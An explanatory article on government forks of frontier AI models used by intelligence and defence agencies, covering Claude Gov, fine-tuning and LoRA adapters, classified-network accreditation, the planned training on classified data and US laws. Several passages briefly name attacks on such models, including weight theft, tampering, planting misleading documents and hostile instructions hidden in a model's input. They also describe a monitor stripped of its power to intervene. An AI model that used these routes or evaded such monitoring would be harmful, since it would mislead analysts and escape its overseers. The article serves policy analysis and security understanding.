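# Security of government versions of frontier AI models used by intelligence agencies

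## What government versions of commercial AI models are, and who uses them

Intelligence agencies now do some of their secret work with AI models that private companies built for the public and then adapted for government. One of the better documented examples is Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers that the American company Anthropic announced in June 2025. Anthropic wrote that agencies at the highest level of national security were already using the models, and that access was limited to people who work in classified environments. It said the models refuse less often than ordinary Claude when given classified material, and work better with intelligence and defence documents, certain languages and dialects, and cybersecurity data. Claude Gov can also run in Top Secret settings, according to a person familiar with the product cited in Washington Technology's *Anthropic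 introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*. Anthropic's announcement did not explain how it made these changes, so an outsider has to start from how companies generally adapt such models.

### From public model to government fork

A large language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, with or without the vendor's consent. Ordinary customers of a closed model such as Claude never hold the weights. They send questions to a data centre that the vendor controls or rents, and receive answers back. An agency cannot send out questions about secrets in this way, so the weights have to come to the agency.

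In the simplest kind of government version, the vendor or a cloud company hosts an unchanged copy of the public model in a data centre that the government has approved for sensitive work. American agencies began with this kind. Before Claude Gov, government customers used two ordinary models, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon Web Services, as Washington Technology notes. Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, also offered Claude on Amazon's cloud in an environment cleared for information up to Secret, according to *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*.

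A hosted model comes without any information from the agency's files. Agencies usually address this with retrieval, in which software searches the agency's documents when an analyst asks a question and sends the relevant passages to the model along with the question. The model uses the passages only for that answer, and its weights do not change. In fine-tuning, the vendor or the agency changes the weights by training the finished model further on a smaller, specialised dataset, which might consist of intelligence reports or requests that the public model wrongly refuses. If someone then maintains the altered copy separately from the public version, it is a government fork, and the vendor's original is its base model.

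These differences determine what a thief would get by stealing the weights. The weights of a hosted public model contain the vendor's work and no government secrets, even if the model regularly processes secret documents. The weights of a fork may contain traces of the text used to fine-tune it, but that text need not be secret, since a vendor can do a lot with unclassified or invented examples. A reader can't tell from "Gov" or "Mil" in a product's name whether the vendor fine-tuned the model or what text it used.

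### Classified networks

*Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) explains that the US government classifies secrets at three main levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Information is Secret if its disclosure could cause serious damage to national security, and Top Secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave. Agencies also place particular sources and programmes in compartments, each with its own list of people allowed access. A compartment might hold the reports of one human agent or the details of one way of breaking codes. Besides a clearance, officers must have a work-related reason to see the information, a rule known as need to know. An officer who works on North Korea is not entitled to read an agent's reports from Tehran, however high the officer's clearance. The rule depends on secrets being kept in separate files, so it is hard to apply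 to a model that has learned from many files at once.

The most sensitive work runs on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet or to less secret networks. An AI vendor cannot monitor how people use its model there or send corrections remotely.

The Defense Department rates cloud systems on its own scale of Impact Levels. Level 5 (IL5) covers sensitive but unclassified data, and IL6 covers information classified Secret. IL7 is less clearly defined. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems, while Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) refers to "highly restricted data". Martin says both IL6 and IL7 go no higher than Secret, but Breaking Defense's reading is more plausible because a separate level above IL6 would otherwise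 have little purpose.

### The suppliers

For nearly two years, Anthropic was almost the only supplier of frontier models, meaning models at or near the most capable level of the day, for classified US networks. In June 2024 the company said it was the first to deploy such models on those networks, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. When it sued the government in March 2026, Anthropic still described Claude as reportedly the only frontier model on the Defense Department's classified systems.

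The department had already begun to pay for alternatives. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, for prototypes of military and intelligence tools. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reports that the prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on the department's classified networks. The article draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, but many of the pages are heavily redacted, and only one contract in the set, OpenAI's, reflects deployment on a classified network.

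On 1 May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies to bring commercial AI onto its IL6 and IL7 networks. That morning it named Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. Oracle joined within hours, according to a Breaking Defense update and Oracle's own release (Oracle, 2026). The official announcement, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists all eight, though some published counts give seven ("War Department" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). Harris and Cho list xAI instead of SpaceX, which is also Elon Musk's company, so their total is the same.

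A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight companies were already on contract while others were still settling details. The department did not say when the models would be available under the agreements. OpenAI told the Los Angeles Times, for *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026), that its entry referred to a deal from earlier in the year.

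The companies also supply different things. OpenAI and Google supply their own models, and one of Musk's companies supplies Grok. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle build models too, but they also own the secure clouds in which other companies' models run, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Nvidia's agreement covers its Nemotron models but not its chips, a source told the Los Angeles Times. Nemotron is an open model, so an agency can inspect it, modify it and in principle fork it without asking Nvidia. Reflection, a start-up that Nvidia backs, also intends to build open models but, according to TechSpot, had not released one when it signed.

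After a dispute over what the military might do with Claude, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and set about replacing it. In September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the move was complete and that users of Maven, the military's main platform for organising intelligence, had switched to other models months before. He mentioned ChatGPT and Grok as the models those users were now comparing with Claude (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the department told the BBC (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*) and MeriTalk (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*) that it had stopped using Anthropic products. Yet several people told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude for intelligence gathering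 and analysis the week before, and described it as embedded in Maven. Their account is hard to reconcile with Michael's, so official statements about which model runs on which secret system deserve some caution.

### Intelligence agencies, the wider military and GenAI.mil

Most of this evidence is about the military. The intelligence agencies overlap with it and are harder to study. Nine of the eighteen members of the US intelligence community belong to the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) belongs to no department. A Pentagon decision to drop a vendor therefore applies to the NSA but not to the CIA. In September 2026, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic but did not bar the company from the federal government as a whole, according to the Associated Press' *Federal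 Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since challenged the ruling.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites two sources who said the NSA was using Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model, in April 2026, while its parent department, the Pentagon, was calling the company a risk. In June, parts of the agency lost access to the successor, Mythos 5, after the administration restricted the model's export. According to an official cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), those who lost access included the agency's red teams, authorised testers who attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses. They had received access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for selected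 organisations. The government lifted the export limits on 30 June. In these accounts, Mythos appears to be a commercial model available to a small group of users rather than a separate government version. As worded, the Pentagon's October statement also covers the NSA, though how it applies to this kind of work is not public.

In August a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The agency has a key role in a voluntary government programme for testing models, but permission to test a model does not mean that the agency uses it on intelligence data. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that the CIA's new Office of Corporate Partnerships has dealt with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX, but these dealings do not show which models the CIA runs.

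The BBC's sources gave a clearer picture of how analysts use the models in Maven, a military platform operated by Palantir. Analysts use Maven to find and organise satellite images and drone footage, and that data then went into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible military targets. Officials also used the system to write one-page briefs that went up the chain of command. Because Maven is a military platform that does intelligence work, military and intelligence uses of the models overlap in practice.

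GenAI.mil is a separate system, the Pentagon's general AI portal. It holds no classified information, and its models are cleared for IL5. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the portal opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added Grok and a version of ChatGPT called ChatGPT Mil on 31 August 2026. People use ChatGPT Mil for planning, policy, logistics and administration. The War Department counted more than 1.3 million users in the portal's first five months, but that figure does not measure how many people use AI on secret networks.

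American policy now provides for customised models. *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), a presidential memorandum issued on 5 June, directs intelligence agencies and the military to adapt commercial or open-source AI and to bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. If a commercial product does not meet their security or mission needs, agencies may use versions that a company or their own staff have customised, or build their own models.

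### Other countries

There is little public evidence from outside the United States. Britain's intelligence services have access to Mythos, a restricted model, through the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*, which relies on Axios. Nothing in the article suggests that Britain has its own version. The French armed forces ministry has an agreement to use models from the Paris-based company Mistral AI, but this does not show that French intelligence services use them. Israeli military intelligence has gone further in one respect, by training a model on intercepted communications. Some US allies also use Maven, an American system, to share intelligence with Washington, according to the BBC's report.

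### What there is to protect

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, a joint commentary with Horowitz, that "the national security enterprise runs on AI infrastructure it does not own." This complicates security because the vendor and the government each have something to protect. The vendor owns the weights of a closed model, which it has spent heavily on, but a copy is now in a building it may not be able to enter. The government's secrets are in the questions analysts type, in the documents that retrieval pulls up and, if anyone fine-tuned the model on classified text, possibly in the weights as well. If the weights do contain secrets, their theft would harm both the vendor and the government.

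The third thing to protect is the reliability of the model's answers, which can fail even if nothing is stolen. If someone tampers with the model or plants a misleading document in the files it reads, an analyst may get a fluent but wrong summary and put it into a one-page brief for a commander.

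## How a government fork is made and how it differs from the public model

No vendor has published a full account of how it made a government fork. The best public source on a single case is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided most of Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon in the company's favour on 27 August. Anthropic lost in the appeals court in September, but in a parallel case. Much of the order's technical description of Claude Gov comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Ramasamy has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the government did not rebut his technical points, and its lawyers relied on his account of how the Pentagon tests models.

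### Why agencies want their own version

In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The prompts were probably questions about dangerous pathogens, which a disease agency has to ask, since commercial models tend to refuse requests that could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic worked with the government and its partner companies to let the CDC use the model in a way that suited its mission. The Pentagon's lawyers later brought up the episode repeatedly, but the court found no sign that the CDC had suspected malice or even negligence, or that it was unhappy with the fix.

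Intelligence agencies face the same problem as the CDC. The vendor of a public model has to train it without knowing who will use it. An analyst who pastes in a report marked Top Secret looks much like a stranger who pastes in a leaked one, and refusing is a reasonable default for the stranger but makes the model useless to the analyst.

Anthropic seems to have solved most of the CDC's problem without moving the agency to Claude Gov, so a fork is not the only remedy. This kind of fix is much harder on an air-gapped network, so the model has to behave properly before an agency installs it there.

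### What Anthropic changed in Claude Gov

The Defense Department began using Claude Gov through Anthropic's partner platforms in March 2025, about three months before Anthropic announced it. The court described three layers of protection around commercial Claude: training that makes the model follow human values and intentions more reliably, software that monitors for harmful use in real time, and a usage policy that contractually prohibits certain uses. Claude Gov keeps some of these protections in modified form.

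The claim that Claude Gov refuses less comes from Anthropic's announcement, not from the court, and the company gave no figures. How readily a model refuses depends largely on its training, so this change is probably in the weights. The improvements Anthropic advertised in languages and in reading intelligence documents are probably in the weights too. The company also said that Claude Gov had gone through the same safety testing as its other models, but this does not show how differently the fork behaved in those tests.

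The monitoring software changed more clearly. On the commercial service, it can detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and in some cases intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score and logs the score. The court found that this monitor cannot intervene or affect the model's behaviour, and that Anthropic cannot see the scores. The agency or the contractor that runs the platform decides whether to read the log.

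Anthropic also loosened the usage policy. As of January 2026, the version that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the two restrictions behind the later dispute. The policy is only a contract, and Anthropic cannot enforce it technically or directly see how the department uses the model. A vendor can change what the policy allows analysts to ask without changing the training that determines whether the model will answer, and vice versa.

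Some government versions may differ from the public product mainly in the software around the model. ChatGPT Mil, which the Pentagon offers for unclassified work, launched with chat, file uploads, projects and custom assistants, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). None of these features requires changing the model's weights. OpenAI also said that data on the platform stays inside the government environment and is not used to train its public or commercial models. Read strictly, that statement does not rule out using the data to train a model built only for government.

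Government versions can also be less useful than public ones. In September, an anonymous official told Vincent about using a paid Claude subscription at home to do in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed the GenAI.mil portal rather than the models. The portal offered no way to connect the models to other software, build agents or use the models inside an email inbox. These missing features would explain a gap in usefulness, though one official's estimate is weak evidence of its size.

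### From base model to fork

A vendor begins by choosing a base model. This is an inference from how companies usually work, since Anthropic has not said which Claude model it started from. The choice is probably a compromise between the newest model and one that a classified data centre's hardware can run at a reasonable speed.

The vendor next fine-tunes the model at its own site, on unclassified material. This too is an inference, though a better supported one. Anthropic said only that it built the models on direct feedback from government customers. But The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, stated in March 2026 that models had until then been able to read classified data but not to learn from it. If that is right, Anthropic made the first Claude Gov models without classified text. The inference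 depends on this report, because Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and so could in principle have supported classified work of this kind.

In the most common form of fine-tuning, engineers collect pairs of requests and good answers. For each pair, the training program adjusts the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to each word of the good answer, given the request and the words before it. To reduce refusals, the engineers might write a fictional embassy cable marked Secret and pair a request to summarize it with a competent summary. After enough such pairs, the model should stop treating the marking as a reason to refuse, even though none of the pairs contains a real classified document.

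Engineers can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and is trained to favor those that score well. Neither method requires the vendor to know what an agency's files contain, though both work better if the invented examples resemble the real files. The customers' feedback presumably helped make the examples more realistic.

### Full fine-tuning and adapters

A model's weights are numbers stored in large tables called matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every one of these numbers, producing a second model as large as the first, with the government's changes spread throughout. Someone with both models could find the changes by subtracting one set of weights from the other, but nothing in the fork itself separates the vendor's work from the government's.

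Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which is now the leading way to make an adapter. It keeps each original matrix W fixed and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added. The number r, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be, and engineers set it far below both d and k. Every entry of B starts at zero, so the adapter does nothing at first, and training changes only A and B. In practice, engineers also multiply BA by a constant that sets the strength of the correction.

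The saving can be very large. In GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Hu and colleagues used as their main example, one of these matrices measures 12,288 by 12,288 and holds about 151 million numbers. At a rank of 4, A and B together hold about 98,000. The researchers adapted only two matrices in each layer, and the finished adapter took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full weights. Storing a hundred customised versions as adapters alongside one shared copy of the model would take about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

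Adapters appeal to governments because they keep the changes in a separate file. The base model can remain exactly as the vendor supplied it, and one copy can serve many groups of users. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* notes that a single server can hold many adapters in memory and use them at the same time. An agency could train one adapter for each compartment and load it only for the officers on that compartment's list. This would restore some of the separation that the need-to-know principle relies on, although no public evidence shows an agency doing it.

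Engineers can easily lose the separation by computing W′ once and storing the result. This avoids the extra multiplication on the server but merges the government's changes into the full set of weights. A small separate file is also easier to carry out of a building, though a thief would still need the matching base model to use it.

Some adapters are larger. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, which control how a model relates the words in a text to one another. In later experiments with open models, Thinking Machines Lab got much better results by adapting the other layers as well. For one model with 8 billion weights, a rank-256 adapter on all layers had 700 million weights, nearly 9% as many as the model itself.

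The same experiments give a rough idea of which government changes would fit in an adapter. Adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but fell behind when the dataset was too large for them to hold. In reinforcement learning they matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1, because a score at the end of an answer carries so little information. In one run on mathematics problems, the lab estimated that the model had to absorb about 320,000 bits, while the rank-1 adapter had 3 million adjustable numbers. An agency could probably use an adapter to get fewer refusals and better-formatted reports, but it would probably need full training to teach the model a new dialect from billions of words.

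Two versions that score equally well may still differ internally. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) compared the weight matrices the two methods produce and found that their mathematical structure was very different. This is a reason to test the exact version that will go onto the secret network, because a good result from a fully fine-tuned fork does not show how an adapter trained on the same examples will behave.

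### Testing, transfer and replacement

The later stages are much better documented than the earlier ones, at least for Anthropic. The court found that outside cloud providers and the Pentagon test the security of each new Claude model the department is to receive, and evaluate the model independently, before approving it for operational use. The testers give the model prompts that imitate real work, then compare its behaviour with model baselines and human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these evaluations, and only responds to the department's feedback and requests. OpenAI's route onto the unclassified portal looks similar. Military Times reported that a former defence official described security testing involving the NSA and the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's network infrastructure.

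Anthropic then hands the model to the department or to a main contractor and has no further part in deployment. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told an appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch" for a model after the handover. The Pentagon had argued that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, but the court found that a deployed model is static. It cannot degrade or change on its own, even after months of processing secret reports, although the reports may remain in chat histories and logs.

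The model is static, and the court accepted that Claude models cannot be updated like conventional software, so Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one. This may mean that the company delivers complete sets of weights rather than separate adapters, but it has not said which method it used for Claude Gov.

Replacing the fork's base model with a newer one means repeating much of the work. An adapter is a correction to one particular W, so the old BA no longer fits when the new model's matrices contain different numbers. Full fine-tuning has the same problem because the changes exist only in the old copy. The vendor can reuse its examples and test questions, but it has to run the training again, and the government has to evaluate the result again. Meanwhile, the agency keeps using a model that the public may already have stopped using.

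The more a government invests in tuning one vendor's model, the more it loses when it switches to another. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the move away from Anthropic, told Vincent and other reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute, because the leading company may change every month. His argument is reasonable, but heavy customisation makes it harder to act on. Whatever Anthropic had trained into Claude Gov did not move to ChatGPT or Grok with the Pentagon's classified work. This is a reason for a government to keep its examples and tests in a form that any vendor can use.

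### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026 a US defence official said the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which companies such as OpenAI and xAI could train military versions of their models on classified data, not just invented examples, according to The Decoder. Earlier contracts of this kind covered only older computer vision models, which interpret images, and commercially available data.

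Engineers would train a copy of the company's model on the classified data in accredited data centres, which an official has formally approved to handle information at a given level of secrecy. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a suitable clearance. Before using any classified data, the department intended to check how well models performed after training on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

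These terms leave unclear who would own the new weights. The government would own the data and the vendor would presumably own its original weights, but the new weights would derive from both. If the training data included surveillance reports or battlefield assessments, the vendor could hardly take the new weights back to its own offices, since a model can sometimes reproduce text from its training. Meanwhile, the government would hold a file containing much of the value of the vendor's main product.

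As of early December 2026, no public report shows that this training has begun, though it could start in secret. The September briefings that Vincent covered were about moving classified work from one vendor's models to another's, which requires no training on secrets.

Retrieval is the obvious alternative. Brian Raymond, whose company Unstructured prepares data for AI systems, argues that it lets an agency limit each analyst to the documents their job requires, according to The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?*. Raymond has a commercial interest in retrieval, but his technical point is sound, because retrieval software can check a person's permissions before it returns a document. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sees a wider trade-off in which too much data creates a security risk and too little makes the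 tools less effective.

The case for training a model on classified data is strongest when the model lacks a skill. Retrieval can give a model the transcript of last week's intercepted conversation, but the transcript will not help much if the model cannot understand the dialect. Israeli military intelligence faced roughly this problem.

### Unit 8200's Arabic model

Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, has trained a large language model on intercepted Palestinian communications. Three Israeli security sources confirmed the project to +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian, whose joint investigation appeared in +972 as *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer, had already discussed the project in a little-noticed lecture at a Tel Aviv conference. These accounts make it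 better documented than any public US example of training a model on intelligence.

The army had first tried to use a commercial model. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, it set up a team to adapt the technology, but OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access to its model or let the unit integrate it into its offline system. (The army later paid to use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud.) Sayedoff said existing models could process only standard Arabic, the language of newspapers and official letters, and not the spoken dialects the unit listens to. After October 2023, reservists who worked on language models at large technology companies joined the unit and brought expertise it had lacked.

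According to one source, the training data contained 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance. The Irish Examiner's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* reports that it included phone calls and text messages. The Jerusalem Post adds that the unit wanted the model to understand Lebanese as well as Palestinian dialects. Much of the material had no intelligence value, but a source told +972 Magazine that even a call asking someone to come outside was "gold" for training, because so little spoken Arabic is written down on the internet.

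None of these accounts names a commercial base model, so the system may not be a fork. Unit 8200 could have started from an open model or trained its own from scratch. Adapters tend to fall short on datasets as large as 100 billion words, so the unit probably changed or created the full set of weights. If so, any traces of private conversations would be spread through the whole model, and the army couldn't remove them by deleting a small adapter file.

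Sources said that the army wanted the model to have language skills and also to answer questions about particular people. Zach Campbell, a technology researcher at Human Rights Watch, objected that the unit had used highly personal information from people not suspected of any crime to build a tool that could later help to establish suspicion. Campbell also warned that such models make guesses, which could incriminate someone.

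Former British and American security officials quoted in the investigation said Israel was taking greater risks than their own countries in using AI for intelligence analysis. The investigation also reported that British agencies were developing their own language models. The CIA had built a tool similar to ChatGPT for open-source information, which does not raise the same problem of secrets in the weights. Unit 8200 was still training its model in the second half of 2024, and the investigation could not establish whether the army had used it.

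## The security rules a model must meet on a classified network

An American agency may not use the finished government version of a model on classified material until a named official has formally accepted the risk of running it. Most of the rules governing that decision predate large language models and cover companies, people, buildings and computer systems. Since 2024, presidents and Congress have added rules about AI.

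To see how the older rules apply, suppose a vendor has fine-tuned a model on invented embassy cables, and an intelligence agency wants to run it on a Top Secret network for analysts who read intercepted messages.

### The company, its staff and the building

The vendor would normally begin with a facility clearance, which covers a company rather than a building. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company, and there must be classified work for it to do. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets most contractors, then examines who owns and controls the company, whether foreign investors or lenders could influence it, and whether its senior managers can get clearances themselves.

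Anthropic received its Top Secret facility clearance from this agency after 18 months of vetting. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the company's usage restrictions were already in place then, so the Pentagon's vetting agency did not treat them as a reason to refuse. The clearance did not approve Claude or any network it ran on, so a vendor's Top Secret clearance is not evidence that its model has passed a security test.

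A vendor does not always need its own clearance. The fork in the example contains no secrets, so a cleared cloud company could install it for the vendor, much as agencies install ordinary commercial software. The vendor needs a clearance once its engineers have to see classified prompts, answers or error reports.

Each of those engineers also needs a personal clearance. Investigators look into a person's finances, foreign contacts, criminal record and past conduct. Automated checks of public and government records continue after the clearance is granted. Only US citizens can hold a clearance, and the limited access that non-citizens occasionally receive goes no higher than Secret. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so the people who can work on the fork at the agency are probably a small part of the team that made it.

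The building must meet Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which covers any place where people handle compartmented intelligence. An official must accredit the place before anyone brings such material in. Inspectors check the walls, doors, locks and alarms, whether conversations can be heard outside, and whether equipment gives off signals that someone could pick up from a distance. If the fork will process compartmented reports, the directive applies to the data centre as well as the analysts' office.

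### The cloud region and its controls

The agency next needs somewhere to run the fork, usually a cloud region, which is a group of data centres that a provider operates as one unit. Vendors often start with approvals for unclassified work. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) sets common security checks for government cloud services, and its High level is for unclassified data whose loss could do severe or catastrophic harm. Impact Levels 4 and 5 add the Pentagon's own requirements for sensitive unclassified data. Claude received all three approvals in June 2025.

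None of them allows a model to handle classified data. IL6 allows data up to Secret and requires separate infrastructure and cleared staff. The Pentagon's published cloud requirements include no level above IL6, which fits the description of IL7 as a semi-official term. For a Top Secret intelligence network, the agency would instead follow Intelligence Community Directive 503 (ICD 503), which has governed the security of intelligence agencies' computer systems since 2008.

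Staff first rate how much harm a failure of the system could do. CNSSI 1253, an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems, calls for separate ratings of low, moderate or high for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality fails if someone steals the reports, integrity if someone alters them, and availability if the system goes down. The example fork would probably rate high for confidentiality and integrity and perhaps moderate for availability, since analysts could go back to reading the intercepts themselves.

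These ratings determine the baseline, the minimum set of controls that the system must have. The controls come from NIST SP 800-53, a National Institute of Standards and Technology catalogue whose fifth revision contains more than a thousand controls and enhancements. The agency would have to limit each administrator to the privileges the job requires, log access to sensitive files, restrict removable drives and check that nobody has altered the software. For this last check, a program can compute a hash of the model's weights, a short value that changes if any weight changes, and compare it with the vendor's hash. Staff then add an overlay, a set of extra controls for systems that hold classified information.

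The cloud provider already handles guards, power and much of the network, and the fork's system inherits those controls. Assessors test the remaining controls and list the gaps. An authorising official, a senior government employee who answers for the decision, then approves the system, approves it with conditions or rejects it. ICD 503 encourages agencies to accept one another's assessments, so a second agency that wants the same fork should not have to repeat the whole process.

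After approval, staff continuously monitor the system by scanning for known software flaws, reviewing the logs and reporting significant changes. The official can withdraw the approval. Replacing the fork with a newer one should count as a significant change, consistent with the Pentagon's practice of evaluating each new Claude model separately.

### Presidential rules for AI

None of these instruments has a rule specifically for model weights. But President Biden's directive of October 2024, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), classed a trained model's weights as "critical technical artifacts", meaning information that would make the model much cheaper for an outsider to recreate or use. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* describes the nearly 40-page memorandum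 as by far the government's fullest statement on AI and national security.

President Trump rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026. The replacement is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the same directive that allows agencies to customise commercial models. It doesn't mention weights, but its definition of AI security presumably covers them. It defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems "from design through deployment", and its definition of AI systems includes models.

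Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that the memorandum directs agencies to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries. The text is weaker for models still held by companies, because it only tells agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies. Companies may refuse these partnerships, which might involve sharing threat intelligence, helping to vet staff or improving the security of data centres.

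For agencies, the memorandum ordered a policy on AI in national security systems by 3 September 2026, and baseline security practices and standard testing methods by 3 October. It also called for a classified annex and allowed parts of the testing methods to be classified, so some of the rules for a government version may never be public. The memorandum also ordered exchanges for sharing models and data between agencies across several secure networks. This could reduce duplicated work, but different people have access to each network, so officials would need to know what a model had learned before they shared it.

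### Laws for fiscal 2026

Congress was more specific in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the annual defence policy law, which took effect on 18 December 2025. Section 1513, the provision most relevant to model weights, orders the Defense Department to write a security framework for AI and impose it on suppliers through procurement rules. It covers systems the department acquires and expressly includes model weights, source code and training data, according to the text reproduced in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's category for its classified and most sensitive military and intelligence systems.

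The example fork exists in at least two places, on the agency's network and on the vendor's servers, where engineers made it. The authorising official's approval covers only the copy on the agency's network. A thief who broke into the vendor's servers would get the same weights without entering a classified building. Section 1513 applies to any company that develops, stores or hosts AI under a contract with the department, so its requirements could cover those servers too.

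The section has weaknesses, however. It requires a progress update to Congress within 180 days but sets no deadline for the framework or the procurement rules. The department also has to weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development. Because the section covers only the Defense Department's purchases, it would not apply to a version of a model that a vendor made solely for the CIA.

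Section 1512 required the department to adopt a cybersecurity policy for AI within 180 days and report to Congress by 31 August 2026, according to the full text in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The policy must cover threats that ordinary computer security rules hardly mention, including tampering with models, copying a model through its answers, and hostile instructions hidden in its input. Section 1533 adds a team to assess AI models and a department-wide framework for doing so, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). Lawfare warned that the department's emphasis on speed could make the assessments focus less on safety than the wording of the law suggests.

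The provisions for intelligence agencies are in Sections 6601 to 6603 of the same act (U.S. Congress, 2025). Section 6603 requires standards for testing AI models in proportion to risk, and a secure environment in which agencies can test a model before acquiring it. It also extends the intelligence community's AI policies, as far as possible, to models "generally available to the public and hosted in classified environments", in the wording given by ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*. Read literally, that phrase describes an unchanged public model on a classified network, not a fork like Claude Gov, which the public cannot use. Those policies probably already cover forks, though, and the new testing standards apply to AI models in general.

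Section 6602 gives agencies chief AI officers and requires them to track how well their systems perform, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* presents the intelligence provisions as less substantial than the guidance that accompanied Biden's memorandum. This criticism is stronger now that Trump has rescinded both the memorandum and the guidance.

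### NSA guidance

Section 6601 of the FY2026 NDAA requires the NSA to issue guidance on defending AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states. The agency must identify which parts of the supply chain or development process would help an adversary most (ETO AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")*, 2025). It may classify the guidance and choose who receives it.

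The agency had already published similar advice in April 2024, when its Artificial Intelligence Security Center released *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with other American agencies and counterparts from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The paper recommends that organisations isolate the storage for model weights and harden the interfaces that give access to them. These measures are sensible for the example fork, but an agency has to adopt them only if its own rules or authorising official require it.

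The table sets out the legal force of the main AI rules.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Mentions weights? |
|---|---|---|
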